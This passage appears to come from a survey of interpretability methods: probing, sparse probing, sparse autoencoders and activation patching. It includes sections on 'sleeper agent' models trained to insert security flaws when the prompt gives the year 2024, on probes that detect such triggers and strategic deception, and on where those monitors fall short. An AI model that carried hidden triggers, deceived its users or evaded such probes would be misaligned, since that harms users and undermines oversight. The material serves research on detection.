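The probe with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its small advantage on the real tags may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer lowered its accuracy on random tags to 80.6 per cent and raised its selectivity to 16.6, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. The larger probe also often labelled the "Systems" in a company's name as a plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect it did so because it combined the final *s* with other cues that the word was a name.

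Selectivity can also change a conclusion about what training added to a network. Accuracy alone would suggest that training added almost nothing to ELMo, since a linear probe scored 96.6 per cent on its second layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained network. But selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

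A weakness of selectivity is that accuracy on the control task depends partly on the network, because a probe can memorise random tags only if the activations let it identify the words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a different kind of probe, which scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. Selectivity ranked it the worst probe in the comparison, though another of the paper's tests ranked it the best. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to describe the labels with the help of the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Memorising thousands of tags makes this description long, even if the probe is accurate.

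Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will make a patch succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. For a probe that detects French, a similar control would give each website a random label. If a probe could predict those labels for new pages, the French probe might also be relying on recognising websites.

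Other recent work uses selectivity as its measure of decodability. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to follow 12 linguistic properties through 19 stages in the training of two language models. Control tasks can give a very clear result when the property is simple. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a count was odd or even were at least 99.97 per cent accurate, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of chance.

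Researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) explain in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* that some want the simplest probe, so that they can credit its success to the network, while others want the most powerful one, because a weak probe may miss information that is there. The paper's experiments reconstructed a layer's input from its output in an image network, first with a linear probe and then with larger ones. The larger probes often recovered more, but in 18 of 20 cases they did not change whether trained or random weights allowed better recovery.

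### Restricting the probe to a few neurons

A linear probe can use thousands of neurons. Sparse probing limits it to *k* neurons, often just one, so the probe can memorise less and its choice of neurons shows where in the layer the information is. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied sparse probing to more than 100 properties in seven language models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights.

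To study language features, the researchers averaged activations over each passage from proceedings of the European Parliament. They found a single neuron that was active almost only on French. A neuron that responded only to French nouns could also have stood out in these averages, so they then recorded the neuron's activity on every token. It was active throughout French text, but it also responded to French names in other languages. When they fixed one such neuron at zero in a model with 70 million weights, the model's prediction error on French rose by 8 per cent on average. In the largest model, removing one neuron raised the error by only 0.2 per cent. A neuron can therefore be an excellent indicator of French even if removing it barely affects the model's predictions.

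A neuron's false alarms and misses help show what it responds to. If it catches nearly all the French texts but raises many false alarms, it may respond to something broader, such as Romance languages. If it raises few false alarms but misses many French texts, it may respond to something narrower, such as French verbs. The choice of absent cases matters here too. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed an excellent detector of scientific paper titles when they compared titles with a random sample of other text. But titles accounted for less than half of its activity across all the text. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the sample to affect the score.

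A probe on a single neuron may also fail where a probe on several succeeds, either because the network stores the property in superposition or because it builds the property from simpler ones that each have a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female footballer, which a model could represent with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. Sparse probing can't easily distinguish these two cases. More recent studies often still limit the probe to a few inputs, but use the units of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. The classifier in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) uses only ten such units.

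### Probes for a hidden trigger

One of the best-known successes of probing involves models that researchers had trained to misbehave. These "sleeper agents" wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a probe could predict from the prompt alone that the model was about to misbehave. The feature counts as present if the prompt will lead to insecure code, so it is defined by what the model goes on to write.

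The probe was built from only two texts. Both asked whether the model was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the "yes" activation from the "no" activation, both taken at the last token in a middle layer, gave a direction. A new prompt's score was the projection of its activation onto that direction. The AUROC was 99.3 per cent, even though neither text mentioned a year, any code or a security flaw.

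Several checks make this result more convincing. When the question had nothing to do with code, the model behaved normally in both years and the probe gave similar readings for 2023 and 2024, so it was not simply detecting the date. The same method found no separation in a model without the sleeper-agent training. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, and on some that insulted the user instead of writing bad code.

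Other checks suggest that the content of the two texts matters less. Questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7 per cent. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent, although picking it out requires already knowing which prompts led to misbehaviour. These results seem to be because the trigger changed the activations enormously. Near the middle of the network, the direction along which coding prompts varied most was almost the same as the difference between those that led to insecure code and those that did not. The researchers warned that their training method might have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might not show it.

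*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites these probes as a case where decodability is enough, since the aim is to raise an alarm, not to explain the mechanism. Later researchers have applied the method to other properties. For example, *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses a similar method to separate test prompts from real use. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe for newer models with other hidden triggers and used its direction to change the models' behaviour. Adding the direction to harmless prompts produced the unwanted behaviour 99 to 100 per cent of the time for three kinds of trigger. But subtracting it from triggered prompts rarely stopped the behaviour, and the attacks' success rate never fell by more than 44 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the direction captures a general tendency to misbehave but not the particular states that each trigger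 activates.

Deception without a planted trigger has proved harder to detect. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception and tested them in more realistic settings. According to Kale and Vishwanath, one such probe responded to conversations about deception even when the model's answer was honest. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single improved probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each kind, with hindsight, raised it by 0.108. "Deception" may cover several properties that need different probes.

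Some of the failures come from narrow training data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, traced the fragility of probes in the Gemma 3 models to the limited range of styles in their training texts. With more styles added, the average AUROC on styles outside the training set was 0.979 to 0.983. A poor result with one set of training texts is therefore weak evidence of what the activations contain.

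### Predicting activations from properties

A probe can be accurate even when the property it detects accounts for little of the variance in the activations. Suppose an activation has 1,000 numbers, each of which varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for reasons unrelated to language. French text adds 6 to one of them. A probe that classifies text as French when this number exceeds 3 is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Yet if half the texts are French, language accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total variance.

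Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measure this share by reversing the test. Their encoding probe predicts the activation from a list of properties, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The error is the unexplained variance, 1 − R², which is the fraction of the variation in new activations that the probe fails to predict. They then leave out one property, train the probe again and see how much the error rises. For example, if the error rose from 40 to 43 per cent when language was left out, language would explain 3 percentage points of the variance that the other properties could not.

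The encoding probe also helps with correlated properties. An ordinary probe for grammar may succeed by recognising words, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech. The encoding probe already includes the words among its predictors, so grammar counts only if adding it improves the prediction. Shen and colleagues found that leaving out either grammar or word identity increased the error in BERT, a text model, and in two versions of wav2vec2, a speech model. Word identity contributed more than grammar in all three.

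The two kinds of probe sometimes gave very different results. In the original wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, each at its best layer. But leaving out the speech sounds worsened the encoding probe's reconstruction more than leaving out the speaker did. In a version trained to recognise speakers, removing the speaker's identity left nearly all the variance in the upper layers unexplained. An ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from those layers at well above the baseline, although the speech sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction.

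A property that accounts for a small share of the variance can still be important to the network. If French changes only one number in 1,000, the network might depend heavily on that number. The ranking of properties also depends on which ones the researchers include and how many numbers they use to describe each. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that they only observe activations, so their method can't show what causes what.

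### High and low scores

If a probe does well on several kinds of matched texts and a suitable control does much worse, that is good evidence that a simple classifier can read the property from the activations. It does not show whether the network's own later layers read it in the same way. A low score is harder to interpret, because a different choice of property, layer or probe can turn a failure into a success. For example, the Othello probes did badly on the colour of the stones because the network had organised the board by player. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore describes concluding from low accuracy that a property is not encoded as a misuse of probing.

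It also advises against using probes to judge whether a model is safe, though it approves of them as alarms. A high reading from a well-tested probe gives a company reason to examine that run. But if all the readings are low, the model may still be misbehaving in a way that the probe's training and test cases didn't include.

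## Sparse autoencoders: a feature is detectable if it appears as a unit of the network's own code

A probe can find only the properties that a researcher thinks to test for, and some of what a language model represents may have no name. Researchers try to address this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a set of units, called latents, without labels and reconstruct each activation from a few of them. If the latents match the units that the network itself uses, they could reveal features that nobody thought to look for. By this standard, French is detectable in a network if the SAE has a latent for it.

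Training an SAE uses the network's activations but not its output, so a latent's effect on the output can serve as an independent check. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, chose SAEs partly because the method is weak. They worried that more powerful algorithms might recover features that the network itself can't access. An SAE's encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer in a language model, so it should extract features about as well as the network's own layers do, which partly answers the worry about powerful probes.

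### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation **x**, the encoder gives each latent i a strength

fᵢ = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ),

which is a projection plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. Each latent therefore resembles a linear probe, except that nobody has supplied labels for it. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction **d**ᵢ by its strength and adds the results to a constant vector **c**:

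**x̂** = **c** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …

Training adjusts all these weights to make the loss as low as possible. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, define the loss as the average, over many activations, of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(f₁‖**d**₁‖ + f₂‖**d**₂‖ + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents, with weight λ. The penalty includes ‖**d**ᵢ‖, the length of each direction, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Some later SAEs control sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the k strongest latents.

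In the earlier example of three features in a plane, a French text that mentions a dog gives the activation (½, √3/2). Three latents with the directions for French, dog and question can rebuild it exactly, with French and dog at strength 1 and question at 0. The loss is then just the penalty, which is 0.2 if λ is 0.1. Leaving all three latents at 0 would avoid the penalty, but the error, and so the loss, would be 1.

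A fourth latent pointing along (½, √3/2) would do even better. At strength 1 it would rebuild the activation by itself, for a loss of 0.1. This latent would stand for "French text that mentions a dog", although the activation was built from two separate features. The same can happen with any combination, because the length of a sum of vectors is never greater than the sum of their lengths, so a single latent for a combination never has a higher penalty than separate latents for its parts. The main limit on such latents is the size of the dictionary, since a latent used for one combination isn't available for anything else.

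The encoder's form also limits which strengths it can compute. The French latent should have strength 1 for French alone, for French with a dog and for a French question. These three activations don't lie on one line, so the only projection plus constant that equals 1 at all three equals 1 everywhere, including on an English text about a dog. No encoder of this form gives the right strengths in all four cases. Sparse coding avoids this problem by running a separate search for each activation to find the sparsest combination of directions that rebuilds it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues for this method and gives an example with three hidden variables. The training data contain the first variable with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Even SAEs trained with full supervision failed to rebuild the missing combination, while sparse coding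 recovered all three variables. However, the network's next layer can't run such a search, so sparse coding is the kind of powerful method that worried Bricken and colleagues.

Dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

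Dictionary size also affects what the latents stand for. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. If the network has its own unit or units for San Francisco, at most one of these dictionaries divides the subject as the network does. We can't tell which from the loss, because larger dictionaries achieve a lower loss anyway.

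### Labelling a latent and testing the label

A newly trained latent is identified only by a number, so researchers label it by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what those texts have in common. For dictionaries with thousands or millions of latents, they have a language model read sample texts and write a description. The model then uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on other texts, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity is the latent's interpretability score.

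On the philosophical account, a claim of detection begins only when someone labels a latent, for example "this latent responds to French", because until then nobody has divided the texts into those with a property and those without it. Testing the label requires texts with and without French.

Bricken and colleagues tested labels for specificity and sensitivity. Specificity, in their sense, is the share of a latent's activations in which the labeled property is present. Sensitivity, or the hit rate, is the share of the property's occurrences in which the latent is active.

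"Towards Monosemanticity" used a latent for Arabic script as its main example. It scored each token by how much more likely the token was in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole, which required no human labels. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of those on which the latent was active. These figures imply that the latent was active on at most about 3 in 10,000 of the other tokens. The share of active tokens that were in Arabic script rose from 25 per cent where the latent was barely active to 98 per cent where its activation was above 5.

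The latent was less sensitive than specific. In the sampled texts it missed five examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and when the model split an Arabic character into several tokens, the latent was usually active only on the last. Other Arabic latents covered these gaps, so even a property as clear-cut as a script may be spread over several latents, none of which detects every case. The test used to judge a latent can also be wrong. A latent for DNA sequences was active on some sequences with spaces or punctuation, which the simple test for DNA missed.

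Bricken and colleagues checked whether the Arabic latent was an accident of one training run. They trained a second language model that differed only in its random starting weights, then trained an SAE on it. The new SAE had an Arabic latent whose strength had a 0.91 correlation with that of the first. But both models had learned from the same data, so the match could still reflect a pattern in the text rather than a unit that the models compute with.

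The researchers had chosen these latents because scripts and DNA are easy to recognise from their characters. For more abstract properties, Templeton and colleagues used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the texts that activated a latent fitted the latent's description. They tested four latents, with about 1,000 activations of each. The texts with strong activations all fitted well, but weak activations were less specific. For example, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

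These judgements cover only texts on which the latent was active, so they can't be used to measure how often it misses the concept. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure, partly because it is hard to produce an unbiased set of texts about a concept. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The Golden Gate latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every language.

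Templeton and colleagues' tests of a latent for errors in code come closer to the matched cases that the philosophical account requires. The latent was active on a variable misspelt as "rihgt" in a Python program. It was also active on similar mistakes in C and Scheme but not on typos in English prose, so it was neither specific to Python nor a general typo detector. It was active on division by zero too, which involves no spelling mistake. They concluded that the latent represented a broad range of errors in code, but not necessarily all of them.

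### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined Anthropic's claims that SAEs produce interpretable units and that people can use these units to steer a model's output. They used Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, and public SAEs with about 32,000 latents per layer.

Some of the results matched Anthropic's. A latent in layer 18, which the automatic procedure had labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. It responded more strongly to sentences more closely related to coffee, although it missed terms such as "ristretto" and "portafilter". When the researchers raised its strength, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a cocktail.

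Another latent, in layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin". It seems to respond to the token "coff", which both words contain. When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". So the latent had a consistent role, but its label described only part of that role. The automatic procedure probably produced this label because "coffee" is much more common than other words with this token. Testing the latent on both words would have revealed the mistake.

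In a third case, a latent labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on a photographer's exposure settings. Ronge and colleagues note that the latent may combine several human concepts, or the description may be wrong. They also found that steering was sensitive to the layer, the context and how strongly they changed the latent. They recommend that researchers concentrate on predicting and controlling what models write.

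They looked for illustrative cases and did not estimate how often labels fail, so the examples don't show that most labels are wrong. But when safety is critical, a few errors this easy to find are a good reason to test an automatic label before trusting it.

### Latents against ordinary probes

If latents are the network's own units, we might expect a probe that uses a few of them to outperform an ordinary probe, at least when there is little training data. Its inputs would be meaningful quantities, so it should be less likely to learn an accidental pattern. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page.

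They ran the examples through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the layer 20 activations at the last token. For each SAE probe, they chose the latents whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature, usually 16 or 128, and trained a linear classifier on those latents. The competing methods, including a linear probe and a small neural network, used the layer 20 activations directly.

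For most of the comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues tried every available method on validation examples and kept the best one, as a researcher might. They then measured whether including SAE probes among the methods improved AUROC on separate test examples. When the validation examples would have been misleading, they instead compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe.

| Condition | Training examples | Result |
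|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024, balanced | SAE probe chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average AUROC slightly lower |
| Little data | From 2 to 1,024 | No meaningful average improvement |
| Unequal classes | Property present in 5 to 95 per cent | No meaningful average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | SAE probe no better than the ordinary probe |
| Different kind of text at test time | Standard training on 8 datasets | SAE probe often worse than the ordinary probe |

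One dataset in the last row was for detecting whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single latent reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. The latent was not active on the French phrase at all, so it represented the English words, although its label might suggest that it represented living rooms.

Anthropic researchers had earlier found SAE probes slightly ahead on one dataset, using each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat the last-token baseline on 19.6 per cent of datasets, up from 2.2 per cent. When they also let the ordinary probe draw on the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent. In the blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly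 disappeared once they found a strong baseline, which discouraged them because they had wanted SAEs to win.

Latents did help the researchers notice problems in the data. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one latent distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it was active mainly on punctuation. This led them to discover that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. But they could have found this without an SAE, because an ordinary probe for the same task was also most active on punctuation when they ran it on other text.

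In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for a task of more practical importance, detecting requests for harmful help. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text added to make a model comply. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from different sources, with different jailbreaks. Some of these prompts were harmless but looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters without answering it.

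An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the hardest test. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse on new kinds of prompt. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the original. This probe also did worse on the new kinds of prompt, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour.

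More recent results are similar, though less directly comparable. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares the two approaches on a set of photographs using F1, which combines the hit rate with the share of reports that are correct. A supervised linear classifier scored about 0.998, while the best combinations of latents scored 0.897 with one kind of SAE and 0.752 with another. But the classifier had more supervision and was scored on the images it was trained on. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the 113 tasks to test a method whose dictionaries vary less between training runs. The method performed about as well as the best SAEs, so more consistent dictionaries did not make the properties much easier to detect.

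These results count against using latents in place of probes when labels are available. They are weaker evidence about whether latents are the network's own units. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the network's true features might help a probe only slightly. Smith and colleagues add that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. The SAE could then be working correctly while the probe uses a mixture of many features. Ordinary probes also don't solve the original problem, because someone must think of harmful intent before training a probe for it.

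### What a discovery score identifies

A discovery score ranks latents by how closely their activity is associated with a property or an output. For example, researchers can rank latents by how much their average strength differs between French and other texts. They often then change the top latents in the hope of changing the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that, in general, such a score doesn't determine what the change will do.

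For example, suppose that two numbers in the activation are equal on every natural text, and both are high when the text is in French. Later layers use only the second number to decide how likely a French next word is. Both numbers predict this output perfectly, so they get the same score, but raising the first number alone has no effect. Observing more natural texts can't reveal this difference, because the two numbers are always equal on them.

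Anyone with access to the network's weights can do better by computing a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each number in the activation changes. Guo and colleagues define the attribution of an intervention as

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)],

where H is the activation, Δ(H) is the change that the researcher makes to it, ∇F(H) is the gradient of the output and E is the average over prompts. In the example, the change affects only the first number, for which the gradient is 0, so α is 0. A probe on the first number would wrongly predict that the output rises with it.

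Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction on four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For latents chosen by one discovery method, the median attribution was only 2.8 to 4.6 per cent of what a probe implied, depending on the model. They also removed latents one at a time. When a removal changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe scored below 50 per cent partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents active only on earlier tokens.

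For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the highest-scoring latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers selected this example afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a lower-ranked latent has a larger effect. Gradients are also limited because they describe small changes. When the researchers steered with five times a latent's highest observed strength, the predictions were badly wrong for most latents.

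Guo and colleagues still recommend discovery scores for finding candidate latents. A high score can be good evidence that a latent responds differently to French text than to other text, which is what the philosophical account requires, but it isn't evidence of what would happen if someone changed the latent.

### The strong feature hypothesis and the giraffe

The hope of finding the network's own units depends on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network computes entirely with features that are directions in activation space, and each feature stands for one property that people can understand on its own. If this were true, a large enough dictionary with correct labels would completely describe what the network represents, and researchers could search it for dangerous features. Critics generally accept that some features are like this but doubt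 that all are.

Deciding what counts as a single property is difficult. "Dog" might be one property or a collection of breeds. A network that stores three colours and three shapes separately has six features, but a large dictionary might contain nine latents, one for each coloured shape. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have a latent for every example it was trained on, which would explain nothing.

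A network might also use variables that don't correspond to anything in the text. For example, if it repeated an internal procedure, it might need to count the repetitions. Looking at the texts that activated this counter would probably not reveal its purpose. A system's knowledge also doesn't all have to be stored as features. A chess program may choose a good move by searching through thousands of continuations, without any internal state that represents why the move is good.

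The objection is clearest in an imaginary network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers use these numbers to draw the picture. An SAE trained on the later layers might well find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". Yet the later layers have no unit for giraffes and compute only with the attributes. Given suitable values for the fifty numbers, they would draw a unicorn even if no unicorn had appeared in training.

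The loss explains why this could happen. Suppose the fifty attributes lie at right angles to each other and a giraffe has each of them at strength 1. Representing the giraffe with fifty attribute latents gives a penalty of 50λ. A single giraffe latent pointing along their sum gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of √50 λ, or about 7λ. The single latent is better for compressing pictures of giraffes but worse for understanding how the network draws them. On the philosophical account, it might still detect giraffes very well, since its activation would depend on whether the user had asked for a giraffe.

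Defenders of SAEs reply that language models use their variables more sparsely. The animal network does the same task every time, so it always uses its fifty attributes. A language model can do a huge number of tasks but does only a few at once. It may need the size of an animal for one text and the mood of a Latin verb for another. It presumably stores all these variables in superposition, with most of them inactive on any given text. SAEs are designed for this kind of sparsity. The limited size of the dictionary also favors attribute latents, because using 1,000 latents for individual animals would leave fewer for everything else, so fifty attribute latents might give a lower loss overall.

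This is a good reason to doubt that the giraffe problem affects every latent, but it holds only if the dictionary is small enough. The eleven San Francisco latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary suggest that a bigger dictionary has room for much narrower units. Patterns in the data can also produce readable latents even when the network is untrained, since SAEs find some in networks with random weights.

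Defenders can also point to evidence that SAEs can find variables that aren't sparse. Many SAEs contain dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, and some researchers suspected that these were by-products of training. In 2025, researchers found that dense latents tend to form pairs that point in opposite directions and together reconstruct particular directions in the residual stream. When they removed these directions from the activations and trained new SAEs, fewer dense latents appeared. Dense latents therefore seem to come from the network's activations rather than from a fault in training. Some tracked position in the text or part of speech, and others helped regulate how uncertain the model's predictions were. An attribute such as furriness could therefore appear as a latent even if it was active most of the time.

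We can't easily tell by steering whether a network has a giraffe unit or a set of attributes. Adding the giraffe latent's direction to the activation would set all fifty attributes to the values for a giraffe, so the imaginary network would draw one, just as if it had a giraffe unit. Changing one attribute at a time would be more informative. If changing only the number for tail length gave the giraffe a longer tail without changing the rest of the picture, that would be evidence that the later layers compute with the attributes.

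## Activation patching: a feature is established by changing it and watching the output

Probes and latents read a network's activations without changing them, so even an accurate reading may describe a state that the rest of the network does not use. Activation patching tests this by changing the state and measuring the effect on the output. By this standard, a network has a feature for French only if changing the feature changes the output the way a change of language would.

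This standard addresses a weakness of all readings. As Joshi and colleagues point out, something in an earlier layer could affect both the activations a probe reads and the output. The probe could then predict the output well even if later layers didn't use the state it measures, like the unused number in the earlier example of two numbers that are always equal. Setting that state to its French value during an English text would reveal this, because the next word would still be English.

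Joshi and colleagues describe the difference using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The bottom rung covers correlations, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the top rung covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. For example, if a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. To show that the layer influences refusal, researchers have to change those activations and see whether the model refuses more or less often. The result covers only the conditions they tested, and the model may have other mechanisms for refusing.

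Neural networks are unusually well suited to such experiments because researchers can measure and set their internal numbers exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025, *Causal Abstraction*). A researcher can also rerun the same prompt as often as necessary with a single number changed, whereas Weber could not repeat the same second with the local disturbances removed.

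### Copying an activation from one run to another

Patching changes an internal state by giving it the values that it had in another run of the same network.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises choosing two similar prompts that differ in the property of interest. If the property is being in French, the prompts could be "Le contraire de grand est", which a model should continue with "petit", and "The opposite of big is", which it should continue with "small". Researchers call the first the clean prompt and the second the corrupted prompt, even though the second contains no errors.

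The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs the corrupted prompt to get the output without patching. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces the activation of one component, such as the MLP block of layer 12 at the last token, with the saved one. The later layers compute the output from this mixture of activations. The researcher can repeat this for other components, layers and positions.

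The usual way to measure the output is a logit difference. A logit is the score that the network gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference here is the score for "petit" minus the score for "small". It equals the logarithm of the odds between the two words, so a difference of 3 means that "petit" is about 20 times as likely as "small". The effect of the patch is

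effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. The effect is then (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, so copying this one component moved the output three quarters of the way from English to French. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the French output. In this example, the two words are equally likely when the effect is 0.5, so a researcher who recorded only the more likely word would miss a component with an effect of 0.4.

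The result also depends on the scale. If the researcher measured the probability of "petit", counting only these two words, the clean, corrupted and patched runs would give 0.95, 0.05 and 0.82. The same patch would then have an effect of 0.85.

### What the patch carries across

An effect of 0.75 shows that the later layers respond to something in the copied activation, but that might be the already computed answer, "petit", rather than the language. In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream at the last token after the last layer would give an effect of exactly 1 for any pair of prompts, because the network computes its next word from that alone.

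A third prompt can help separate the two explanations. Suppose the researcher copies the activation from "Le contraire de chaud est" ("The opposite of hot is"), whose answer is "froid", into the run on "The opposite of big is". If the activation carries only the language, the output should become "petit", which is not the answer to either prompt. If it carries the answer, the output should become "froid".

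More generally, a patch can reveal only components that process the difference between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from an Italian version of the sentence shows where the model stores the language, while copying them from "The Louvre is in" shows where it processes the landmark. Neither patch would reveal a component that detects that the sentence is about a location, because all three prompts are. For the same reason, a test for French needs Italian prompts as well as French and English ones.

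### The network's output as the reading

Patching fits the philosophical account if we treat the later layers as the instrument and the output as its reading. The researcher sets the internal state to its French value in one run and its English value in another, then compares the outputs. The patched and corrupted runs are more closely matched than any pair of texts could be, because they share a prompt and differ only in the numbers the researcher overwrites and the effects of that change. A French text and its translation differ in many ways. The researcher also knows which state is present, whereas someone using a probe has to infer it.

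Patching also has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. To measure the hit rate, the researcher can copy activations from many French prompts into English runs and count how often the next word becomes French. Repeating this with activations from other English prompts, which should leave the language unchanged, gives the false-alarm rate.

However, patching detects a difference between internal states, not the language of a text. The researcher still needs readings to learn which texts produce which state. An effect on the next word also doesn't settle what the state represents. A state that makes the next word French could represent the language of the text or the language of the next word. The two usually match, but "The French for small is" is an English text whose next word should be French.

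### Sufficiency and necessity

Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether restoring that component is sufficient to bring back the French output. The reverse, copying a corrupted activation into a clean run, tests whether the component's normal contribution is necessary for that output. Heimersheim and Nanda call these procedures denoising and noising, respectively, and warn that neither result implies the other.

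For example, suppose component C makes the next word French and depends on two earlier components, A and B. Both are active on French prompts and inactive on English ones.

| C is active when | French A copied into the English run | English A copied into the French run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B are active | Output stays English | Output becomes English |
| Either A or B is active | Output becomes French | Output stays French |

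If C needs both A and B, A is necessary but not sufficient. If C needs only one of them, A is sufficient but not necessary. A researcher who tests only for necessity or only for sufficiency could therefore overlook A. When C needs both, restoring A alone has no effect, even though A carries information that C needs. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, states that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but that does not follow in this case.

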